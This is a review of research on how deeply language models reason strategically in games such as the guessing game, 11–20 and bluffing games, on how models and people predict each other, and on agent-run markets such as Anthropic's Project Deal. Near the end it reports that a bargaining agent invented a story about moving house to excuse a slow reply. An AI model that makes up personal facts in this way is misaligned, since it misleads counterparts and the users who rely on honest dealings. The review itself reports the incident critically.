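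A model may score low in a prisoner's dilemma because it deliberately cooperates, rather than because its reasoning is shallow. Every player at level 1 or above should defect, so a model that chooses to cooperate looks like one that chooses at random. Jia and colleagues compared the models with people on only one game, where 17 of the model versions they tried scored higher than people.

### Tests on models from 2026

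In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) built four games to rule out memorised answers. The published solutions no longer work in these games, and each level of reasoning leads to a different move. Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

One of the four games is a modified 11–20 game, in which players ask for 50 to 70 points and get 24 more for asking exactly two less than the opponent. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In another game, five players sit in a ring and the right answer changes irregularly from level to level (20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and so on), so a model can't succeed by subtracting the same amount each time. The other two are an auction in which losers also pay their bids and a game in which two players make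 demands on a fixed total.

Zhang and Sarkar either described the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, to the model or let it look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models. The percentages imply about 20 trials per model at each level.

| Game | Model knows the opponent's level | Model sees 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
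| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 1–3% |

The lowest figure in each row of the first column is Sonnet 4.6's. When the task needed more than four steps, it usually stopped one short, although the steps it took were correct. For example, against a level-4 opponent, who asks for 62, the best request is 60, which earns 84 points. A model that stops one step early also asks for 62 and earns only 62 points. When the other three models knew the opponent's level, they were right at least 71% of the time in every game, at depths of up to ten steps, whereas people rarely go beyond three.

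The second column may understate the models' ability. The past moves shown to the models contained random errors, but Zhang and Sarkar counted only the best response to an error-free opponent as correct. By their formula, a level-1 opponent in the demand game demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually demands less. Against that opponent, the "correct" reply of 18 would earn 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 would earn 10.5 but be marked wrong.

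### What changes a model's depth

Training in reasoning has the clearest effect. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four open models on all 144 two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. Each model played every game in four equivalent forms. The three models from 2024, which lack built-in reasoning, scored near level 1, as did people who had played the same games. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 2.07. In games with two equilibria, GPT-OSS coordinated in roughly half of pairings, about as often as people did, while the 2024 models did so in 17% to 33%.

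Ferraz and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. A simple statistical test could recover which action the model's own payoffs favoured, but not which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. This is consistent with a level-1 player, who treats the opponent as random. However, the test detects only simple patterns, so it could have missed information stored in another form. It found no trace of the opponent's incentive in GPT-OSS either.

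Model size is an imperfect guide to how deeply a model reasons in the guessing game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model family, under 360 combinations of settings, with 30 simulated players per combination in the guessing game. From 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), larger models mostly guessed lower, as deeper reasoning would predict. The 32-billion-parameter model broke the pattern and guessed 44.44 almost every time. That is the highest number left after two rounds of deletion, so the model may have begun the textbook argument and stopped there.

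The 3-billion-parameter model answered about 0.9 when Teo ran it heavily compressed and about 44.5 when he compressed it less. The first answer was an error caused by the heavy compression, so an agent would have been wrong to take it as a sign of expert play.

Model size predicts the fitted level even less well across model families. Jia and colleagues found that a Granite model with 3 billion parameters had a higher level than Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, in all 13 games. They also found that asking a model to write out its reasoning raised its level in some games and lowered it in others. Claude 3 Opus's level rose from 1.1 to 4.3 in a zero-sum game and fell from 3.4 to 0.3 in a cooperative one.

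Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Teo concludes that it raises the level at which a model starts, but his evidence comes from a public goods game in which four players each have 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so a player always loses 0.6 tokens by contributing one. Instruction-tuned models opened with higher contributions, further from the equilibrium, which is to contribute nothing. This seems to show that instruction tuning made them more cooperative rather than raising their starting level. Ferraz and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 before and after instruction tuning in their one-shot games and found almost identical choices.

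### Adapting to an opponent

A model may be able to reason about an opponent much more deeply than it usually does. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested eight models from 2025, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt stated how the opponent reasoned, most of the models could respond correctly at great depth, and their errors in the guessing game were often arithmetic slips. When the prompt did not, six of the eight most often stopped at level 3 or 4 in 100 trials of the guessing game. In 21% of o3's runs and 37% of those by Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, the written reasoning continued past the final answer and then returned to it.

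Just changing the description of the opponent changed how deeply the models reasoned. Seven of the eight models most often stopped at level 2 or 3 when the prompt said they were playing a human, and six chose the equilibrium when it said they were playing an expert.

Watching an opponent has produced less consistent results. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) paired six models of the GPT-4o generation in 15 games of 30 rounds each and collected 14,400 choices. The models' average levels were low, between 0.4 and 1.2, and hardly changed from one opponent to another. However, the basic prompt didn't include the opponent's earlier play, so the models had nothing to adapt to. It also allowed only a single number as the answer, so the models couldn't reason in writing. When the prompt included a record of earlier rounds, the fitted level of all six models rose. A conversation with an adviser,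 played by the same kind of model, lowered it for five of the six. The study did not compare the models with people.

Kader and Lee had each model play ten rounds of the guessing game in a group with ten copies of itself. All except Gemini 1.5 came close to the equilibrium by the last round, and the reasoning models got there faster. Like Nagel's subjects, models can get there by reasoning the same one or two steps from each new average, without thinking more deeply.

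Teo found no such movement in the public goods game. People in the earlier experiment he used for comparison cut their contributions by about 0.9 tokens a round, while Qwen models of every size, on average, kept theirs steady or raised them. When the prompt identified the final round, the largest model still contributed in nearly every test. Teo concludes that these models are static level-k players, which recall a level of reasoning suited to the kind of game and keep to it.

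The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In a group of identical copies, no copy contributes much less than the others, so even a model that closely tracked its partners' contributions would have little reason to reduce its own. When Teo stated the others' average contribution directly, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token they gave, as cooperative people do. Teo also notes that larger models in a 2026 comparison by Affonso did defect in the last round.

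An agent can therefore expect a model to respond to information about the other side in the model's prompt, but has less reason to expect it to detect a pattern across several rounds of offers. If the selling agent wants a model buyer to take another bid into account, it should state plainly that the bid exists instead of hoping that the buyer will infer it from a firm price.

### Rules of thumb

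Step-by-step reasoning never settles on a number in the 11–20 game, because the best response to a request for 11 is to ask for 20 again. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found no model that followed this cycle. Some turned to the Nash equilibrium, which requires a random choice among the numbers from 15 to 20, but repeatedly picked the same one or two of those numbers. Others chose numbers that stand out, such as 11, 19 or 20.

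The researchers also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's wording more random, from 0.25 to 0.75, but the choices barely changed. Each model had its own rule, and the rules didn't resemble familiar human biases. A model that writes "I should randomise" may therefore be very easy to predict. A request for 18 earns 38 against a player who always asks for 19, while no request averages more than 20 against a player who really follows the equilibrium.

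A choice that looks like a rule of thumb can also be sensible. In the modified 11–20 game, the four models that Zhang and Sarkar tested identified level-9 opponents almost perfectly from their past moves. Zhang and Sarkar counted 50 as the correct response, but in 64 of 80 trials the models chose 70, the level-0 request. Because the opponents made errors, requesting 50 would have earned about 68 points on average, while requesting 70 guaranteed 70 points.

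Language models' bluffing seems to be more habit than strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven language models play a game in which each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides when to challenge the other's claim. In the equilibrium they computed, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3 or more. The language models bluffed with low numbers only 11% to 73% of the time, and a single fixed rate for each one predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model did.

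### Lambda for a language model

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also estimated lambda for the five models that gave enough valid answers in the bluffing game. In February 2026 they measured 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.85 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.62 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If two options were one point apart, a player with a lambda of 1.11 would choose the better one 75% of the time, and a player with a lambda of 0.53 would choose it 63% of the time. The lambda estimates depend on an approximate payoff formula. Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't compare them with estimates for people, because lambda depends on the units of payoff.

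A model can have a low lambda and still be predictable. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models with usable answers cooperated about nine times out of ten, but the same method put lambda at about 0 for every one of them, which would mean random choice. Their behavior was highly consistent, but the payoff formula didn't describe the pattern.

Lambda also depends on how the operator runs the model. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a language model judged which of two boxes a coloured ball had come from, a task with no opponent. Its fitted lambda had no upper limit at a temperature of 0, and fell from 13.25 at 0.5 to 8.93 at 1. In their strategic games, however, Kader and Lee found that temperature had little effect on depth. An agent usually can't see a counterpart's temperature, so it shouldn't assume that a lambda fitted to one company's system applies to another's,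 even if both use the same model.

Ferraz and colleagues compare language models with people more fairly, because both played the same games on the same payoff scale. The three older models were about twice as sensitive as people to how much more an action would earn against an opponent who plays at random, while GPT-OSS was about as sensitive as people.

### Many copies, one mistake

People in a group reason at different levels, so an agent that misjudges one person may be right about the next. Teo found that each Qwen model concentrated on one or two numbers. Raising the temperature spread the guesses around the same point but did not add players who reasoned at other levels. When Teo pooled differently configured models, the spread of their choices rose from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

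Newer models also cluster in how they play. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared seven models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, in a game about two developers racing to build AI. It used 60 runs of each model and 340 runs by people. GPT-5-nano mostly played safe and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly took risks, while people's play varied much more and overlapped with that of several models. A classifier using the first five rounds correctly identified 63% of GPT-5-nano's runs but only 33% of the human runs. An agent may therefore find it easier to recognise a familiar model than a person.

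Different models can also play alike, at least in competitive games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and 51,906 trials. The models played similarly when interests conflicted but differed in how often they cooperated. According to Teo, the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least. When an agent moves from one company's model to another's, it can therefore reuse more of what it learned about price competition than about willingness to cooperate.

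Giving a model a character to play doesn't remove the clustering. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of how similarly models act in coordination games, gave models 50 personas based on the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. The personas made the models' choices more like people's but didn't qualitatively change the main results.

Clustering can make the agent's total gain much less predictable, as the bicycle sale shows. Suppose the agent has 100 similar bicycles to sell and a final offer of $220 for each. As before, accepting an offer gains $20 over the dealer's price, while holding out gains $60 if the buyer gives way and nothing otherwise. The agent thinks each buyer has a 50% chance of giving way, so it holds out every time and expects to gain $3,000 in total. If the buyers are 100 people who decide independently, it will almost certainly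 gain between $2,400 and $3,600. If they are 100 copies of one model that all act alike, it will gain either $6,000 or nothing.

The agent can exploit the clustering by dealing with one copy first. If that copy gives way, the agent holds out against the rest and gains $6,000. If it doesn't, the agent accepts the other 99 offers and gains $1,980. The expected gain is $3,990, and the agent no longer risks gaining nothing. With independent human buyers, testing one would reveal little about the others.

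This works only if the copies have the same underlying model and similar instructions. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game in three ways and ran ten games with each. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with low numbers about 59% of the time under all three descriptions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time when the rules came as a story about claims and challenges, and about two thirds of the time when they came as a formal or bare list of payoffs. Two buyers that run on the same model but work for different companies may therefore behave differently, and the agent should test one from each company before it relies on the pattern.

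## What AI models and people expect of each other

The selling agent probably runs on a language model too. That model makes assumptions about how people choose before any buyer writes, and a buyer who knows the seller is an AI makes assumptions about it. Experiments from 2024 and 2025 suggest that both sides tend to overestimate how rational the other is.

### Models predicting people

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared five models' predictions with people's actual choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each of the 9,831 problems, so the researchers knew what share of them chose each option.

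A gamble's expected value is the amount it would pay on average over many tries. People's choices follow expected value only loosely, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the models reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, their predictions followed expected value much more closely than people's actual choices did.

| Model | Correlation of its predictions with expected value | Correlation of its predictions with people's choices |
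|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's predictions of human choices were closer to expected value than Llama 3 70B's, but no closer to the choices people made. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys were closer to the human choices than its predictions for humans were.

When GPT-4 Turbo answered without reasoning first, it made a different error. It seems to have ignored the probabilities in some problems. Its answers' correlation with expected value dropped to 0.41, but their correlation with people's choices was still only 0.60.

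The method explains only part of the gap between models and people. With step-by-step reasoning, each model made one either-or prediction per problem, so it couldn't predict that, say, 60% of people would choose one option. Such predictions can also match an either-or rule perfectly, which the shares of people choosing each option can't. But the models leaned towards expected value almost as strongly when Liu and colleagues asked them to estimate the shares directly.

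An agent that relied on such predictions in the sure-6 game would let its counterpart decide, even if the counterpart made mistakes often enough that taking the sure 6 would be better.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets (or of electric shocks) by how strongly each showed that the person liked a particular item. For sweets, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with a model of rational choice and 0.97 with people's rankings. People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the rational model. People interpret other people's choices as if they were rational, even though they don't choose very rationally themselves.

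This makes the error hard for a user to catch. If a buyer types $220 by mistake and the agent reports that he values the bicycle at about that much, the user will probably believe the report, because she would have drawn the same conclusion.

### Naming the opponent

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 in 16 guessing-game experiments that other researchers had run with people. The prompt described the rules and the opponents, and each model played each version 50 times. Four of the five usually guessed well below the human average, and the paper concludes that models tend to overestimate their opponents.

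The human average is the wrong benchmark for that conclusion, though, because a player who predicts the others perfectly should also guess below it. The table also shows the guess that would have hit the target exactly, given what people guessed. All three groups had 18 players and used a fraction of two thirds.

| | Students of various subjects | First-year economics students | Game theory conference audience |
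|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best guess | 24.0 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 23.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.0 | 22.6 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.8 | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7 | 41.8 | 37.8 |

By this measure, the models clearly overestimated only the experts. Four models guessed 5 to 10 points too low against the conference audience. Three of those four guessed slightly too high against the economics students, which means they underestimated the students. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception throughout, guessing around 40 whoever it faced.

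The four models that responded to the description of their opponents adjusted their guesses in the right direction but by too much. Replacing economics students with game theorists lowers the best guess by about 7 points, but these models lowered their guesses by 11 to 19. If a user tells an agent that the buyer is a professional dealer, the agent should adjust its forecast by less than its model suggests.

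Some of the adjustments had no good reason. With only two players, 0 is the best guess against any opponent, yet the same four models averaged 21 to 26 against students and 10 to 15 against a conference audience. In another of the original experiments, angry people guessed higher than a control group, but sad people did not. All five models raised their guesses against angry opponents, but three also clearly raised them against sad ones, with GPT-4o going from 22 to 31. Similarly, a buyer who mentions a terrible week could shift an agent's forecast even though the buyer is no easier to bargain with than before.

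These experiments may exaggerate how much a model's beliefs change with the opponent, because the prompt also told the model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed 6.7 on average against people who score well on a test of careful thinking, and 41.9 against people who score badly. In one explanation it wrote that, as a low scorer, it would go with its first instinct. Its guess therefore reflected both its prediction about others and the role it had been assigned. An operator who wants a model to predict what the buyer will do should describe only the buyer, without telling the model that it shares the buyer's abilities.

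### Whether newer models still overestimate people

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play the two-thirds guessing game in October 2025, with 50 trials for each of three descriptions of the opponents. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. When told that their opponents were human, these 21 typically guessed 20, which would have been a good guess in most of the human experiments, where the best answer was between about 19 and 24.

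Models may have learned this from published results about a famous game, without getting better at predicting people in other situations. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited such studies in one of its explanations. Kader and Lee suspected something similar because their models reasoned far fewer steps when the fraction was 4/3.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison involving 2026 models. It tests 20 models against records of people in economic games and personality surveys. In one test, each model predicted how a whole population would play. The researchers measured how far, on average, the predicted answers would have to move on a 100-point scale to match the real ones. In another test, each model answered repeatedly as a single player, and the researchers pooled its answers.

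| Model | Error when describing a population | Error when answering as one player |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.9 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5 | 24.2 |

The newest models describe people somewhat better than the two older ones do. The measure gives only the size of an error, not its direction, so we can't tell from it whether their remaining error is still an overestimate of people's rationality.

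The difference between the columns is more useful to an agent. The prompt in the second test described the model only as a player in an economics game, so the model may have been choosing for itself rather than imitating anyone. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models maximise expected gains by default in their own choices. An agent should therefore ask its model how 100 buyers would respond to a price, not what the model itself would do as the buyer.

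The guessing game shows how much the default can matter. When the prompt mentioned only "other players", GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra each gave answers 35.5 points away from people's. They probably answered 0 almost every time, since a constant 0 would be off by exactly the human average, which is usually in the thirties. In Kim's experiment, GPT-5 typically guessed about 22 once the prompt said the opponents were human.

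Huang and colleagues also had the models play against recorded human players. The prompt included the group averages from earlier rounds. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of sessions, but we can't tell how much better than chance that is without knowing the size of the groups. Newer models were not always better at anticipating people, since GPT-5.4 won only 8% of sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%.

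A model that predicts the average correctly may still be overconfident about individuals. Across nine tests, including the surveys, Claude Opus 5's predictions varied only about half as much as people's answers. If an agent relied on these predictions, strangers' answers would too often fall outside the range it expected.

So the overestimate is now small in one well-known game when models are told that their opponents are people. The newer results don't show whether it has also shrunk for choices between gambles, where Liu and colleagues measured it most directly.

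### People facing models

People reason more steps when they think their opponents are sophisticated, as Agranov and colleagues found with graduate students. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested whether people treat language models the same way. In April 2024, 72 students played a three-player guessing game for £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

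The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by about 7. Much of the shift came from students who guessed 0: three did so against people and eleven against the models.

Strong reasoners were more likely to name 0 against the models. Barak and Costa-Gomes counted students as strong reasoners if they had found the winning answer of 0 in a two-player game, could respond correctly to numbers they were shown, and acted consistently with their own predictions of what others would do. About a third of this group named 0 against the models, compared with about a tenth of the other students, though the paper's counts for the group are slightly inconsistent. With so few people, the difference could still be due to chance.

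Six of the eleven explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected everybody to cooperate by naming 0 so that all could share the prize. Any other shared number would have split the prize just as well, so these four students expected both goodwill and equilibrium play.

Both expectations were wrong. The models were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which were already old at the time, and both had answered 50. The mistake did not hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two players who name 50. Even a student who named 0 was closer to the target, which in that case was 22.

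The order of the rounds weakens the result. Students always played the models after the human opponents, so they may have guessed lower because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people came first, which gave students the most time to think. Without that session, the gap falls from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant, although the rise in zeros is about as large.

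A later experiment, reported in *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), found almost no adjustment. Just over 200 volunteers played a game in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Each volunteer could submit a plan for each of three tournaments: one with only human opponents, one with some language models added, and one with equal numbers of people and models.

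People most often concentrated on five states, doing so in 55% of their plans in the first tournament, 50% in the second and 48% in the third. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people treated models much like human competitors.

There are other explanations. Concentrating on five states was associated with the best results in all three tournaments, so even someone with accurate beliefs about the models had little reason to abandon it. The prizes were signed books and a lunch with one of the researchers, which may not have motivated people to think the problem through three times.

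People took all of the top ten places in every tournament, including the one in which models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied half of the plans. Anyone who expected the models to play brilliantly was therefore wrong. In that tournament, 27% of the models' plans and 7% of people's fell into the simplest category, which includes near-equal splits between the states.

So an agent can't assume that people will become more careful when they learn it is an AI. Some will play very differently, and they may be the ones who reason best.

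### Models facing other models

The other two descriptions of opponents in Kim's experiment were "other AI models" and "AI models like you". For the 21 models that guessed lower against AIs, the typical guess dropped from 20 against humans to 0 against either kind of AI. Twelve of them, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, guessed 0 in most trials against each kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical guess fell less, from 20 against humans to 9 against other AI models and 7.5 against AI models like itself.

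Guessing 0 makes sense against an opponent that also guesses 0, but many models guessed higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 against everybody, and Claude 3 Haiku guessed 33. Based on the models' average guesses against AIs, a game among all 28 would have had a group average of 8.6 and a target of 5.8. Any model that guessed above 0 and below 11.5 would have beaten the twelve that usually guessed 0. Those twelve overestimated AIs as a group more than they overestimated people.

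The words "like you" lowered the average guess slightly further in 20 of the 21 models. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 5.1 to 0.9. Kim interprets this as self-awareness and says the models rank themselves as the most rational players. A simpler explanation is that a player who knows the others will reason exactly as it does can go straight to the Nash equilibrium of 0, even if it doesn't consider itself especially rational.

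Students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment who expected a chatbot to name 0 were wrong in 2024. Given these results, the same expectation would have been right by late 2025 about many leading models that believed they were playing other AIs. A student who named 23 against two models that named 0 would have lost, because the target would have been about 5.

### When the expectations meet

Suppose ten players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Eight are ordinary people whose numbers average 37, as Nagel's students' did. The ninth has heard that an AI is playing, expects it to reason perfectly, and picks 0. The tenth is a model that expects people to be rational and picks 10, about what Gemini 1.5 Flash guessed against students. The average is 30.6 and the target is 20.4, so the ninth and tenth players both lose to anyone who reasoned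 two steps and picked 22.

The ninth player would have been wrong to name 0 even if the model had named 0 too. Her best number would then have been about 21, compared with 22 when the model names 10. One very rational player hardly moves the average of a group of ten, so her best number depends mostly on how the other eight play. An agent in a market can make the same mistake if it prepares for the cleverest competitor and overlooks the others, who place most of the bids.

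Without the eight ordinary players, neither side would discover its mistake. If five people named 0 and five models named 10, the target would be 3.3, and everyone would see low numbers that seemed to confirm their assumptions. An agent that has dealt mainly with other AIs, or with people who treat it as a perfect reasoner, may have predicted accurately for a long time and still be wrong about ordinary buyers.

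In the guessing game somebody always wins the prize, so these errors only change who gets it, but in games where both players could gain, they can reduce the total payoff. In the traveller's dilemma with a 5-cent penalty, students claimed 280 cents on average. If a person and a model each expect the other to reason all the way to the equilibrium, both claim 180 and receive 180. If only the agent makes this mistake and the other player claims 280, the agent receives 185 cents by claiming 180, when it could have received 284 by claiming 279.

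A bicycle sale can fail in the same way. Suppose an AI agent asks $260, and the buyer, who would pay $240, knows the seller is an AI. He assumes it has calculated $260 as the lowest price it can accept, so he makes one low offer, calls it final and prepares to look elsewhere. The agent assumes a rational buyer would say "final" only if he meant it, and lets him go, although $240 would have suited them both. The agent could have prevented this by saying that its asking price was negotiable.

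## Systems in use: security patrols and AI agents trading for people

In April 2011, the US Coast Guard began using PROTECT, a program from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. The Coast Guard had too few boats to guard every terminal and pier all day, and an attacker could learn any regular timetable by watching. PROTECT therefore chose patrols at random, but scheduled more of them where an attack would do more harm.

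PROTECT treated the problem as a game in which the Coast Guard first commits to a set of patrol probabilities, and the attacker observes them and picks a target. Earlier programs from the same group, which scheduled checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on flights, assumed an attacker who always picks the best target. PROTECT instead assumed a quantal responder, who makes errors but picks better targets more often.

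A small example shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose one boat can guard either a ferry terminal or a pier. An attacker who hits the unguarded terminal gains 6, and the Coast Guard loses 10. An attacker who hits the unguarded pier gains 4, and the Coast Guard loses 2. Attacks on a guarded target achieve nothing. When the boat spends 60% of its time at the terminal, the attacker gains 2.4 on average from attacking either target. A planner who expects a perfect attacker will keep the boat at the terminal just over 60% of the time, which makes the pier the slightly better target. But a quantal responder hardly notices the difference, and attacks the terminal almost half the time.

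| Time the boat spends at the terminal | Expected loss, perfect attacker | Expected loss, attacker with a lambda of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 60% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 76% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The second schedule is the best response to an attacker with a lambda of 1.5. It leaves the Coast Guard 0.3 worse off if the attacker is perfectly rational, and 1.0 better off if the attacker makes errors as predicted.

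The designers had no attack records to estimate lambda from. Eric Shieh, Bo An, Tambe and colleagues explained in a 2012 paper that they took a range of values that seemed plausible to experts and chose 1.5, which did well on average across that range.

The case for quantal response came from experiments with volunteers. In a game designed by Rong Yang, Tambe and colleagues, each player chose which of eight gates to attack after seeing the reward behind each one, the penalty for meeting a guard there, and the probability that a guard was present. Schedules based on quantal response generally lost less to these players than schedules designed for a perfect attacker. The group later improved its predictions by assuming that people weigh the reward, the penalty and the chance of a guard separately, instead of combining them into an expected payoff. But volunteers playing for small sums are a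 weak substitute for terrorists, who may plan for months and care about things the game leaves out.

It is even harder to tell whether PROTECT worked in the field. Attacks on ports are so rare that one would expect a quiet year with a good schedule, a bad schedule or no attackers, so Shieh and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence. Patrols had followed a recognisable weekly pattern before PROTECT and no longer did. A team that played attackers judged that deterrence had improved. People who worked in the harbour said the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere, although it had no more boats than before. This evidence suggests that patrols became harder to predict, which any sensible random schedule might have achieved, but it doesn't show that real attackers choose like quantal responders.

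Trials of AI agents that trade for people have the opposite weakness. Researchers can easily count deals and compare prices, but these agents have no written model of the other side to inspect.

### A market run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the company, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and used the answers to write the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging platform without consulting their users again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees afterwards exchanged the goods.

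Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, only one of which counted. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned of this difference only after filling in a survey about the results.

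| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |

The average item sold for about $20, so users with the weaker model lost roughly 12% or 13% of the price, whether they were buying or selling. This may overstate the effect, because the comparison includes only completed deals and the Opus agents may have found more eager trading partners. The gap may also be smaller for goods with a well-known price. In retail negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more.

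One item was an old folding bicycle that needed repairs. An Opus agent sold it for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent had said it could spend up to $100 on the right bicycle. The Opus agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. The Opus agent doesn't seem to have made much use of what it knew about the buyer, and it might have held out for more if it had.

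The stronger model's advantage may also come from knowing better what an item is worth, rather than from being better at predicting people or other agents. Opus asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Much of the gap was already there in the asking prices, which the agents set before hearing from any buyer. The experiment didn't record what the agents believed about each other, so it can't separate these explanations. The researchers could have asked each buying agent to guess the lowest price the seller would accept, then compared the guess with the price the seller had given its own agent.

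Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. Sellers who gave such instructions received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Buyers who gave such instructions paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be chance. The agents could follow instructions about style. The bicycle's buyer asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent played one who wiped away tears and tipped his hat throughout.

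This kind of performance can mislead a counterpart that looks for clues in messages. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. The agent had made up the move, and Anthropic suspects it was imitating a person online. If the agent had been selling furniture, a buyer's agent might have concluded that the seller was in a hurry to clear a flat and made a low final offer.

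Users with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for users with Opus, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, but 28 people are too few to rule out that users noticed a little. A company that runs such agents still shouldn't rely on complaints to learn that its agent misjudges counterparts.

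### What an agent learns from a short chat

A model of the counterpart is of little use to an agent that doesn't know what its own user wants. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel from September, measured how well agents knew their users' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then bargained with each other over the books. Each person also ranked ten of the books so the researchers could compare this ranking with the agent's.

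The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would get 50% right. Ten books form 45 pairs, so the agent typically got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing.

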